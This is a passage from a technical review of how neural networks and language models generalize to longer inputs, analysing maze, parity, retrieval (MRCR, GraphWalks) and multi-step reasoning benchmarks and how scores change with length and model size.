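However, the well-formed expressions in the length tests were flat, with no nested parentheses. The same network scored 0% on "((id))", where "id" stands for a number or variable. This expression has five tokens, well within the training length, but nested expressions were rare in the training data. In a flat expression, "id" and operators alternate, so a network can judge it by checking neighbouring tokens. The test measures whether a network can apply such checks to a much longer text, and provides little evidence about long chains of dependent steps.

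Adding expressions with two to four levels of nesting, which made up about 30% of the training data, let the large network handle up to seven levels. But its accuracy on long sequences fell to 74.5% at length 100, 82% at 500 and 75% at 1,000. Wei measured both abilities before and after the change, so this is a rare case in which a fix was shown to move a failure from one measure to another. However, the fix was a change in the training data, and a larger network might have managed both.

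One success on a synthetic task refutes the claim that scaling can never remove a length failure, but it doesn't show how often scaling does so. Wei appears to have trained only one transformer of each size, and Anil and colleagues found that training settings alone can greatly change results on longer inputs. The task had five kinds of token, and its training data covered all the patterns that a flat expression requires, whereas data for natural language rarely covers all the patterns needed.

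The size needed for success also depended on the architecture. Wei's main subject was a neural cellular automaton, a network that updates a grid by repeatedly applying the same local rule. With fewer than 19,000 parameters, it too was perfect up to length 1,000 but failed on nested expressions. A version with 1,210 parameters scored 100% at length 500. By repeating a suitable rule, a small network could do what the transformer needed many more parameters to do.

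### Mazes that changed in size and in kind

Convolutional networks that repeat their layers have extrapolated much further. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on images of mazes 9 pixels wide, with at most 30 repetitions of a block of layers. The networks had to mark the route from start to finish. With more repetitions, they solved 97% of mazes 59 pixels wide and 74% of mazes 201 pixels wide. Of the 100 mazes at the larger size, 20 had a single wrong pixel and none had more than seven. The paper also shows a solved maze 801 pixels wide, which took 20,000 repetitions, equivalent to about 100,000 layers.

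Two changes to earlier designs made this possible. The network received the original maze again at every repetition, so the problem remained available throughout the computation. Training also sometimes started from a partial solution, which taught the block to make progress from any point, regardless of how many repetitions had come before. Without the repeated input, every network failed on the 59-pixel-wide mazes. Feed-forward networks, whose layers each have their own parameters, also failed on these mazes at a depth equal to 30 repetitions.

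The same approach worked on parity. A recurrent network trained on strings of 32 digits gave the correct running parity for more than 97% of strings of 512 digits. This task was easier to learn than LaMDA's, because the network received the right answer at every position during training, whereas LaMDA received only the final one.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, confirmed the result for size and then changed the mazes in other ways. With 3,000 repetitions, the network from Bansal and colleagues solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 pixels. But the start was a dead end in all its training mazes, and when the start could have several exits, accuracy on mazes 9 pixels wide dropped from 100% to 72%. The share of failures stayed about the same in larger mazes, so distance was not the cause.

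Loops caused a larger drop. The training mazes had none, so each had only one route to the finish. As Knutson and colleagues added loops by removing walls, accuracy fell rapidly, and repeating the layers more than 30 times did not help. (Encircling groups in Go also form loops.)

The network's mistakes suggest that it had learned to solve mazes by dead-end filling, which means filling in every dead end, then the new dead ends this creates, until only the route is left. This method always gives the right answer in a maze without loops, whatever its size. It leaves loops in place because they contain no dead ends, and the network also left loops in its answers. On 143,000 mazes that began at a dead end, with various sizes and numbers of loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong. Unlike the network, dead-end filling also works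 when the start has several exits.

Filling dead ends and finding the shortest route give identical answers on every maze of the kind used in training, whatever its size. The perfect scores at 99 pixels were therefore no evidence that the network could find the shortest route in general. Its learned rule failed on a different kind of maze even at the trained size, whereas the rule learned in the parity experiment failed when the number of ones went outside the trained range.

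Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes 9 pixels wide that included some loops. Removing each wall with just 1% probability greatly improved accuracy across the whole range of tests. As they added more loops to the training data, overall accuracy kept rising, but the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. These networks no longer behaved like any algorithm the researchers could identify.

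## Tests of finding passages in a long context

The logic puzzles and mazes in the last section required more steps as they grew. Retrieval tests lengthen the text while keeping the number of steps nearly constant, so they come closer to measuring the effect of span alone. Language models have improved greatly on these tests within a year, though not steadily, and it is hard to tell how much of that comes from model size.

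### From one hidden sentence to eight identical requests

In the simplest retrieval test, the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The tester repeats this with longer texts and with the needle in different places. The passkey tests and Verma's planted facts work this way. These tests are fairly easy because nothing else in the text resembles the needle, so an attention head can locate it by matching a few words from the question.

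*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed that a passage's position matters as well as the length of the text. The researchers gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that document appeared in the stack. Models did best when it came first or last. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents. The first document is the farthest from the question, so accuracy did not simply fall with distance.

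By 2024 many models had nearly perfect scores on the one-needle test, which made it useless for comparing them. Hsieh and colleagues built RULER, a set of 13 tasks, partly for this reason. Some tasks add decoy needles or require finding several needles at once, and others involve tracking variables or counting words. Most models that did well with one needle became much less accurate on the full set as the text grew. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores, reports that only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Jamba 1.5 Large stayed above 90% at 128,000 tokens, and that GPT-4 scored 81.2%.

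Laboratories have quoted MRCR v2 (multi-round coreference resolution) more than any other retrieval test in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 traces it to a 2024 paper by Vodrahalli and colleagues. OpenAI published the version now in use and corrected it in December 2025.

A test item might give the model a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing and an assistant supplies them. Eight times, at widely spaced points, the user asks for a poem about otters, using exactly the same words, and the assistant writes a different poem each time. At the end, the user asks for the fifth otter poem again, word for word. The model has to find the eight matching requests, work out which came fifth, and copy the reply that followed it. These steps are the same whether the conversation is 8,000 tokens long or a million.

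The second step causes most of the difficulty. An attention head that matches "poem about otters" would match all eight requests, so it would divide its attention among them. To pick out the fifth, the model also needs their order, which it can get from its representation of position or, if it reasons in writing, by listing the poems as it finds them and counting.

The score is the match ratio, a measure of how closely the model's reply matches the right text, averaged over all items. A reply with the wrong poem can earn some credit for words the two poems share, so the score is not exactly the share of items answered correctly. A model that found all eight poems but picked one at random would copy the right one an eighth of the time, so it would score at least 12.5%. Near a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do much better than that, scoring 18.5% and 16.4%.

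The kind of text between the needles also matters. Chroma, which makes a search database for AI applications, describes a test in which a model carries out a fixed number of operations on a Python list. The tester pads the program to various lengths. Padding it with operations that cancel each other out hurt performance more than padding it with print statements. A model's range in tokens therefore applies only to the kind of filler used in the test.

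### A decline that longer inputs exposed

OpenAI has published eight-needle scores for five recent models. The figures below come from its pages *Introducing GPT-5.4*, *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), the GPT-5.6 announcement, and *GPT-6 Astra*. A dash means these pages give no score.

| Tokens in conversation | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
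| 8,000–16,000 | 89.3% | 91.4% | 93.0% | – | – |
| 16,000–32,000 | 95.3% | 97.2% | 96.5% | – | – |
| 32,000–64,000 | 92.0% | 90.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| 64,000–128,000 | 85.6% | 86.0% | 83.1% | – | – |
| 128,000–256,000 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| 256,000–512,000 | – | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1 million | – | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.2's published scores stop at 256,000 tokens, and at every length up to that point they meet a 75% threshold. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which accepts a million tokens, and its score fell to 57.5% and then 36.6% on the longer conversations. The two models differ by at most 2.3 points at every length they share, so GPT-5.2 would probably have declined similarly. The larger window seems to have exposed a failure that was already there, as *Long Context Benchmarks* also argues.

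*Long Context Benchmarks* lists a window of 256,000 tokens for GPT-5.2 but adds that some configurations had 400,000, and The Next Web (2026) reports 400,000 for the intervening GPT-5.3. OpenAI had also offered a million tokens before, in GPT-4.1. The usual description of this episode as a jump from 256,000 tokens to a million is therefore too simple, and OpenAI might have been able to test GPT-5.2 on some conversations longer than 256,000 tokens.

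GPT-5.5 followed about seven weeks after GPT-5.4 and doubled the score at the longest lengths. Whether its reliable range grew depends on the required score. At 80%, the range grew from 128,000 tokens to 512,000. At 85%, it shrank from 128,000 to 64,000 because GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% on the next group of conversations, though it did better on the group after that. A three-point difference may be noise, but with a high threshold, noise of that size can change the range.

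Scores on short conversations are a poor guide to scores on long ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gained ten points between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and nothing beyond. Google's models show a similar pattern in figures collected by *Long Context Benchmarks*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% at 128,000 tokens, up from its predecessor's 77.0%, but both scored 26.3% at a million. Vodrahalli and colleagues found roughly the reverse in 2024, when Gemini models scored lower than GPT and Claude models on short texts but lost less as the text grew.

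GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, then reached 96.3% on the longest conversations. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, thought that OpenAI might have solved a long-standing problem with long contexts. If the required score is 95%, the failure does appear to be gone on this task, which has eight matching requests and up to a million tokens. (OpenAI gives no figures for Astra below 256,000 tokens, but a large dip there would be surprising.) If the required score is 99%, the failure has only moved to longer conversations, starting somewhere between 512,000 and a million tokens. The result doesn't show what would happen with 50 matching requests or ten million tokens.

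Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models of November 2026, do not appear to have published eight-needle scores.

### A newer model that did worse

Anthropic's scores rose sharply and then fell. *Claude Opus 4.6* reports 76% on the million-token version of the test, four times the score of Sonnet 4.5. A month later, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gave 78.3%. The system card may explain the difference. Models split text into tokens differently, so some items that fit within a million of OpenAI's tokens exceed a million of Anthropic's. Anthropic therefore scored the model twice, once on the full set, using an internal version with a longer window, and once on only the items that customers could run.

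The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, did far worse.

| Tokens in conversation | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000–256,000 | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| 512,000–1 million | 78.3% | 32.2% |

*I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reports this decline alongside a gain on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, where Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%. Opus 4.7 was therefore not a weaker model in general. With a pass mark of 75%, however, Opus 4.6 passed at both of these lengths and Opus 4.7 failed at both. A developer's next model can fail a retrieval test that its predecessor passed.

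Opus 4.6 most likely scored higher because it could write out more reasoning. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says his understanding is that Opus 4.6 got its score by using a very large budget of reasoning tokens, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. The system-card summary also reports that Anthropic credited Opus 4.6's advantage to a mode with 64,000 tokens of reasoning. If so, the older model may have had more room to list the candidate poems and check their order, without being any better at finding the right one in a single pass.

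Opus 4.7 also splits text into tokens differently, so the same input can take up to about 1.35 times as many tokens as before, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*. A conversation of 256,000 tokens would become at most about 346,000. Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on conversations longer than 512,000 tokens, so the extra length cannot account for Opus 4.7's score of 59.2%.

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic and posts as bcherny, said the company was phasing out MRCR because the test stacks distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long contexts. He said future system cards would instead report GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow links through a large graph. Anthropic had already left MRCR out of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This is a reasonable argument about which test best predicts ordinary use, but the failure is still real.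 Contracts with many similar clauses and logs with thousands of similar entries naturally contain distractors too.

### Why size alone cannot get the credit

None of these comparisons isolates depth or scale. Laboratories do not publish the number of layers in their leading models. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* lists that model's parameter count, architecture and training details as undisclosed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 produces each token as quickly as GPT-5.4, but the company had also redesigned the system that runs it, so the equal speed does not show that the two networks have similar depth.

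The closest thing to a comparison of model sizes is between OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Between 512,000 and a million tokens, the cheapest model, Luna, scored 41.3%; the middle one, Terra, 72.5%; and the largest, Sol, 73.8%. The large gain from Luna to Terra and the small one from Terra to Sol are weak evidence that size matters up to a point, because OpenAI does not say whether the three had the same training data or how many layers each has.

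Test settings can also shift a score by more than a new model does. *Long Context Benchmarks* found three scores for GPT-5.2 at around 256,000 tokens: 77.0%, 70.0% and 63.9%. The testers allowed different amounts of reasoning effort and averaged the results differently. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting but reported GPT-6 Astra's best score at any setting. This difference is unlikely to explain a jump from 74% to 96%, but the Opus scores suggest that reasoning can raise a score by tens of points.

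Retrieval can also improve greatly without a larger network. Hu and colleagues restored a small model's single-fact retrieval just by rescaling its attention scores. Laboratories may have made similar changes, changed how their models represent position, or trained on more long conversations with repeated requests. Any of these could raise an MRCR score without added layers.

Controlled comparisons of open models, such as Hsieh and colleagues' study of the Yi family, are still the best evidence that increasing a model's size by itself helps it find passages in longer contexts. The Yi models date from before 2025, and nobody outside the laboratories can run the same comparison on GPT-6 Astra.

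## Tests of combining scattered evidence in a long context

In the MRCR retrieval test, a model must find one passage and copy it. Many real questions require the model to combine facts from several parts of a document. Tests of this ability give different results for how much a longer text by itself harms performance, largely because they lengthen the text with different kinds of material.

### Describing where the evidence lies

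Qin and colleagues proposed three measures of difficulty to go with length. Evidence scope is the share of the text that a question needs. Evidence dispersion is the share of the unneeded text that lies between the first piece of evidence and the last. For a text of *L* tokens, with *S* tokens of evidence and *H* tokens from the start of the first piece to the end of the last,

scope = *S* / *L*

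dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

The third measure is the number of dependent steps in the derivation graph described earlier. Qin and colleagues call this reasoning depth, but "depth" here does not refer to the number of layers in a network.

Suppose a town history of 1,000 tokens records in tokens 101–120 that a mill opened in 1850, and in tokens 701–730 that it burned down in 1890. The question is how long the mill stood. The evidence takes up 50 tokens, so the scope is 5%. It spans 630 tokens, 580 of which are not evidence. The whole text has 950 non-evidence tokens, so the dispersion is 580/950, or 0.61. The two dates can be looked up separately, but the subtraction needs both, so there are two dependent steps, lookup and then subtraction.

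| Version of the document | Scope | Dispersion | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in tokens 701–730 | 5% | 0.61 | 2 |
| Fire in tokens 141–170 | 5% | 0.02 | 2 |
| Fire "in the year the bridge opened", with that year in tokens 901–920 | 7% | 0.81 | 3 |

Dispersion depends only on the positions of the first and last pieces of evidence, so nine passages in one paragraph and a tenth at the far end of the document can score the same as ten passages spread evenly. It is also a proportion of the text's length, so the same value means a larger gap in a longer text. A dispersion of 0.61 means 580 unneeded tokens between the two dates here, but about 122,000 in a text of 200,000 tokens.

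### Small effects on ordinary documents

Qin and colleagues applied these measures to LURCH, a set of 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources. The texts range from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and include financial reports, novels, scientific articles and chat histories. They dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the text. In the median question, the evidence takes up 0.66% of the text, and 65% of the questions need at least two dependent steps.

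They gave the questions to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, averaged three answers per model, and fitted this regression:

expected score = σ(α_task + α_model + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃ + β₄*x*₄)

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The α terms give each task and each model its own baseline, and the four *x* terms are the logarithms of length, scope, dispersion and steps, put on a common scale. The next table gives the predicted change in score when one measure moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a task and the others stay fixed. The last two columns show how much a longer text lowers the score when each of the other measures is low or high.

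| Measure | Change in score (points) | Cost of a longer text when the measure is low | Cost when it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | −1.7 | – | – |
| Evidence scope | −2.1 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.1 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| Dependent steps | −1.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

Longer texts reduce performance more when the evidence is scattered. Qin and colleagues describe this decline as sharp, but the difference between scattered and local evidence is less than one point. The comparison covers only the middle half of the lengths within each task, so going from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens would presumably reduce performance further. The differences for scope and dispersion are statistically significant, but the one for steps is not.

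The span between the pieces of evidence could produce this pattern on its own. When the text doubles in length, that span also doubles if dispersion stays near one, but it barely grows if dispersion stays near zero.

Scores were also lower when several difficulties were combined. The 164 questions that were above their task's median on all three measures, but extreme on none, scored 5.4 points below average. The 345 that were high on only one measure, but extreme on it, scored 2.8 points below. Questions with both highly scattered evidence and many steps did worst, at 8.0 points below average, but 62% of them came from SciTrek, a test of counting and comparing across scientific articles. Without SciTrek, the deficit was 2.3 points.

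These are associations, and questions with scattered evidence may be harder for other reasons. Adding the three measures to a regression that already included the task, the model and the length improved its predictions by only 0.6%. Measurement error may partly explain why the improvement was so small, since a language model counted the steps and a second one agreed with its count on only 66% of questions. The study also left out the strongest models. Luna is the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and the larger of the two Qwen models has 27 billion parameters.

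### Following links instead of looking them up

GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, fills the prompt with a list of links between randomly named nodes. Some questions ask for a node's parents, meaning every node that links to it. A model can answer these in a single step by checking every link in the list. Other questions ask for a breadth-first search for all the nodes exactly *N* links away from a starting node. Each round of lookups in this search depends on the results of the previous one. The F1 score reaches 100% only if the model lists every correct node and no incorrect ones.

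Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives these scores.

| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3% | 83.3% | 85.9% | 68.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9% | 95.5% | 85.7% | 74.3% |
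| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 79.4% |

When the text grew to a million tokens, Opus 4.8's score fell by 16 points on one-step questions about parents and 18 points on searches, while Mythos 5's fell by 2.5 and 12. If the required score is 95%, the point of failure on the one-step questions moved from below a million tokens for Opus 4.8 to beyond the tested lengths for Mythos 5. Neither model reaches 95% on searches, even at 256,000 tokens.

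Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Anthropic changed how it scores questions whose correct answer is an empty list and reworded the search prompt, but it took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI. LLM Stats' public ranking, *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, lists Mythos Preview at 80.0%, which equals the average of its search scores at the two lengths, but lists GPT-5.5 at 45.4%, which is its score at a million tokens alone. GPT-5.5's average would be about 59.6%.

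Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.5% on that ranking, while Opus 4.7 scored 41.2% in a comparison by R&D World. The same mismatch may account for part of this apparent decline, as R&D World warns that its sources group lengths differently.

Cherny had said that GraphWalks would replace MRCR in Anthropic's system cards, but the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published six weeks after the Mythos 5 card, listed only ProgramBench under long context. In that test, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation, so the scores cannot be added to the table above.

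### When the whole text is evidence

The logic puzzles of Al-Negheimish and colleagues have an evidence scope close to 100%, because the proof uses every rule and fact in the text. Accuracy fell far more on these puzzles than on LURCH. GPT-5.5, the best of eight models, stayed highly accurate up to chains of 16 rules and fell to 67% at 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate through 12 rules, but its accuracy dropped steeply between 14 and 16 and at 22 was near the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the other models were near 50% once chains exceeded 10 rules.

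The median puzzle with a chain of 22 rules has 62,000 tokens. Most rules have several conditions that must all hold, and each condition has its own chain of rules and facts. As the main chain grows from 10 to 22 rules, every two added rules lengthen the text by about 70% on average. Opus 4.7's steep drop therefore came with a large increase in the amount of material to check.

The control experiment described earlier uses the same texts for questions of every chain length, but it doesn't fully separate these causes, because questions with shorter chains also need fewer of the rules and facts. Some of the harm attributed to extra steps may come from the need to combine more evidence.

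Limits on output length account for some failures. Al-Negheimish and colleagues let most models write up to 64,000 tokens and the Qwen models up to 82,000. The Qwen3.5 models often reached the limit before answering, even on chains of 10 rules, where the median text was only 2,500 tokens long. A higher limit might help them. The other models' reasoning stopped getting longer as the puzzles grew, so the limit is a less likely explanation for their errors.

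### Answering "no" too soon

As the puzzles grew, several models increasingly answered that the statement did not follow, whether or not it did. Their correct "no" answers were often lucky. At 22 rules, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements, but it named the missing fact in its summarized reasoning for only 34 of them. In others it named a fact that could be proved, or gave no reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the missing fact in its reasoning for 11% of its correct rejections.

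In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) found the same behavior on a different task. They gave eight models the reference lists of real scientific papers and asked whether a chain of citations, followed in either direction, connects one paper to another. The papers form separate groups of 100 to 250, and two papers are connected only if they belong to the same group. Tran and Saparov used recent papers so that the models were unlikely to have seen the citations in training.

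When the path between two papers had 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to nearly every yes-or-no question and did no better than guessing.

A second experiment shows that the form of the question can affect accuracy as much as the distance does. When Tran and Saparov asked which of four papers was connected to the starting one, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 68% of the time and Qwen3.5-35B 72%. They then added a fifth option, "none of these", which was never correct. Luna's accuracy fell to 14% and Qwen's to 15%, and both models wrote about half as much text. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%.

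The texts, paths and correct answers were identical in the two versions. Luna and Qwen could often find the connected paper when the question guaranteed that one existed, so they failed with the extra option because they stopped searching too early. A reliable range measured with yes-or-no questions may therefore understate how many links a model can follow.

### Near misses in the wrong places

Evidence can be hard to find even when it is short and in one place. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, or 128,000 tokens, and asked for the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. The evidence is a single block, so its dispersion is zero by Qin and colleagues' measure. Jain and Velingker then planted eight decoys, each a run of five strings with one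 pair in the wrong order, either scattered through the list or grouped with the right answer.

| Model, with high reasoning effort | No planted decoys | Eight scattered decoys | Eight decoys grouped with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

Grouping probably helps because a cluster of almost-ordered runs stands out, which narrows the search. The collapse with scattered decoys is harder to explain. A list of 26,000 random strings already contains about 430 runs of five that are in order except for one swapped pair in the middle, so adding eight more should hardly matter. Scattered decoys did much less damage in word lists from real documents, where Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%.

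The models could write at most 16,000 tokens, and most failures came from reaching that limit. GPT-5.4 scored 92% on the version without planted decoys when it could write 128,000 tokens. More output also raised scores on the harder versions, but never to the level of the basic task. Jain and Velingker also retried five questions on which Opus 4.6 had reached the limit, this time allowing it 64,000 tokens. It reached the new limit on some and declined to answer the others after writing at least 50,000 tokens.

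Opus 4.6 also fell from 97% to 23% when the question asked for the longest ordered run instead of a run of five. A model can stop once it has found five ordered strings, but it has to check the rest of the list to be sure that a run is the longest.

### Gradual declines and sudden drops

A summary score can hide how a model fails as texts grow. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on eight abilities, seven of them at a series of lengths that doubled from 8,000 tokens to a million. (The coding test started at 32,000.) For each of these seven abilities, they averaged the scores along the curve:

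average = Σ (ℓ_(*i*+1) − ℓ_*i*) × (*s*_*i* + *s*_(*i*+1))/2 ÷ (ℓ_*n* − ℓ_0)

Here *s*_*i* is the score at length ℓ_*i*. Because each length is twice the one before, the interval from 512,000 tokens to a million carries half the weight, and all the intervals up to 128,000 together carry 12%.

Two invented models could both average about 62% and still suit different users. The first scores 90% at 8,000 tokens and loses five points with every doubling, ending at 55% at a million. The second scores 80% at every length up to 512,000 tokens, then falls to about 9% at a million. The second is clearly better for someone who works with texts of 400,000 tokens, and the first is better for someone who needs a million.

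The overall ATLAS score combines such averages with results on two tests at their original lengths. On average, it was 24% lower when the lengths ranged up to a million tokens than when they stopped at 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped the least, by 8.5%, and the score of one version of GLM-4.7 dropped the most, by 60.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest over the shorter range, and Opus 4.6 scored highest over the longer one.

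Some of these losses are sudden because the researchers cut out the middle of any text that exceeded a model's context window. GPT-5.2, whose window is well below a million tokens, averaged 88% on retrieval without the longer texts and 47% with them. The cuts may have removed the passages it needed, so the drop is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 uses text that it can read.

Losses also varied by ability. GPT-5.2's average for finding the passages that answer a question fell from 75% to 31%, but its average for learning a classification task from examples in the prompt was 98% over the full range. Learning from examples may decline less because many examples carry the same information, so missing one seldom changes the answer.

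On GraphNIAH, scores fell in different patterns as paths grew longer. With the test's three kinds of question combined, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83% to 87% on paths of up to 16 papers and 59% on paths of 32, so a test that stopped at 16 would have missed its decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell steadily from 71% on paths of 4 papers to 52% on paths of 32. GPT-5.6 Luna and the three Qwen3.5 models dropped from about 65% at 4 papers to between 39% and 48% at 8, then levelled off.

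### Whether length itself does harm

Tran and Saparov also lengthened the text without adding evidence. They kept the groups of papers within the same range of sizes, scattered the papers' entries through the text, and filled the remaining space with unrelated material. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71%, 64% and 60% at those lengths. Neither model's score changed by a statistically significant amount.

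This is evidence against a collapse at long lengths, but not against a moderate decline. With 100 questions at each length, the most used in the experiment, the results for Gemini are compatible with anything from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 2. The total effect of length on scattered evidence in LURCH was about two points, too small for this experiment to detect, so the two studies don't conflict. Luna also had less accuracy to lose, because it answered no counting questions correctly at any length.

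*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) suggests that extra text does harm even when the model has found what it needs. In the logic puzzles, models did worse in longer texts even when they only had to check whether a statement appeared among the listed facts, probably because every added line looked much like the line they needed.

These results mostly fit together if extra text does harm in proportion to how much of it a model has to examine. Someone tracing citations can skip computer code, and can also skip unrelated papers because no chain of citations from the starting paper leads to them. In GraphNIAH, unrelated papers did no more damage than other filler. But every line of a logic puzzle might matter, and so might every string in a list that contains one ordered run.

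Jain and Velingker tested something close to this idea by shortening the strings so that a 128,000-token text held 60,000 of them instead of 26,000. With more than twice as many places to check, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. However, this explanation is incomplete if longer text still lowers accuracy after a model has retrieved everything it needs.

Short texts can also be hard. *CL-bench Life* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, contains 405 tasks based on group chats, personal notes, activity logs and similar records. In one task, the model must read a long chat in which a book club keeps changing its plans, and work out when and where the club finally agreed to meet. The texts average 19,000 tokens, but the best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.4, solved only 19.3% of the tasks. Success was not strongly related to length. In group chats, models often mistook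 one person for another.

### Larger models on the same questions

GraphNIAH included three Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. Their scores all fell to between 34% and 42% on the longest paths, and none of the models answered any counting questions correctly. The models therefore failed at about the same distance despite an elevenfold increase in parameters. They use only some of their parameters for each token, but the number used also rose, from 3 billion in the smallest model to 17 billion in the largest.

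GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the cheaper Luna. It scored 75% on paths of 8 papers, where Luna had already dropped below 50%, and 54% on paths of 32. But on yes-or-no questions, Sol also defaulted to "no" at 16 or more papers. Using Sol instead of Luna moved some failures to longer paths but did not remove the default to "no".

Newer training may matter more than size. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on paths of every length, though Google does not say how large either model is. Flash was also the best at counting, but its accuracy fell from 79% to 25% as the groups grew from 100 to 250 papers.

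The LURCH, logic-puzzle, PredicateLongBench and GraphNIAH studies did not test GPT-6 Astra. Its near-perfect MRCR scores do not show how it would do on these tests, since GraphWalks results show that a model can be nearly perfect at one-step lookups across a million tokens and still make many errors when it has to follow a series of links.

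## Errors that accumulate over long tasks, and help from written reasoning and tools

A model that follows 30 links correctly and the 31st wrongly ends up at the wrong node, just as if it had gone wrong at the start. Long tasks therefore demand much more accuracy at each step than short ones do. The simplest account of this assumes that every step fails with the same probability *e*, independently of the others, and that one error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then

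success = (1 − *e*)^*n*

For a required success rate *q*, the longest task is *n* = ln(*q*)/ln(1 − *e*), which is close to ln(1/*q*)/*e* when errors are rare.

| Required success | Steps at *e* = 1% | Steps at *e* = 0.1% | Steps at *e* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |
| 80% | 22 | 223 | 2,231 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete with the same chance of success. When a model is already accurate, this takes only a small gain in accuracy. Going from 99% to 99.5% per step doubles the length, and going on to 99.75% doubles it again. A model whose accuracy on short questions seems to have levelled off may therefore still be improving quickly on long tasks.

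Success still declines with task length at any error rate above zero, and the length at which it falls to 50% is always 69 times the length at which it falls to 99%. Making each step more reliable therefore moves failures to longer tasks. It removes them only if task length is limited and the error rate per step, *e*, falls to about (1 − *q*) divided by the largest number of steps, where *q* is the required success rate. A million-step task with 99% success requires an error rate of about one in 100 million steps.

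Real models can break these assumptions and do better or worse than the formula predicts. If a model with a 1% error rate notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, so it can work ten times longer. A model whose error rate rises as it works will do worse than predicted.

### Carrying out a plan supplied in advance

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

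The tested models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models went many more turns without an error than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first turn.

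Models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they had to do only one part of each step, either looking up numbers or adding two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when models kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

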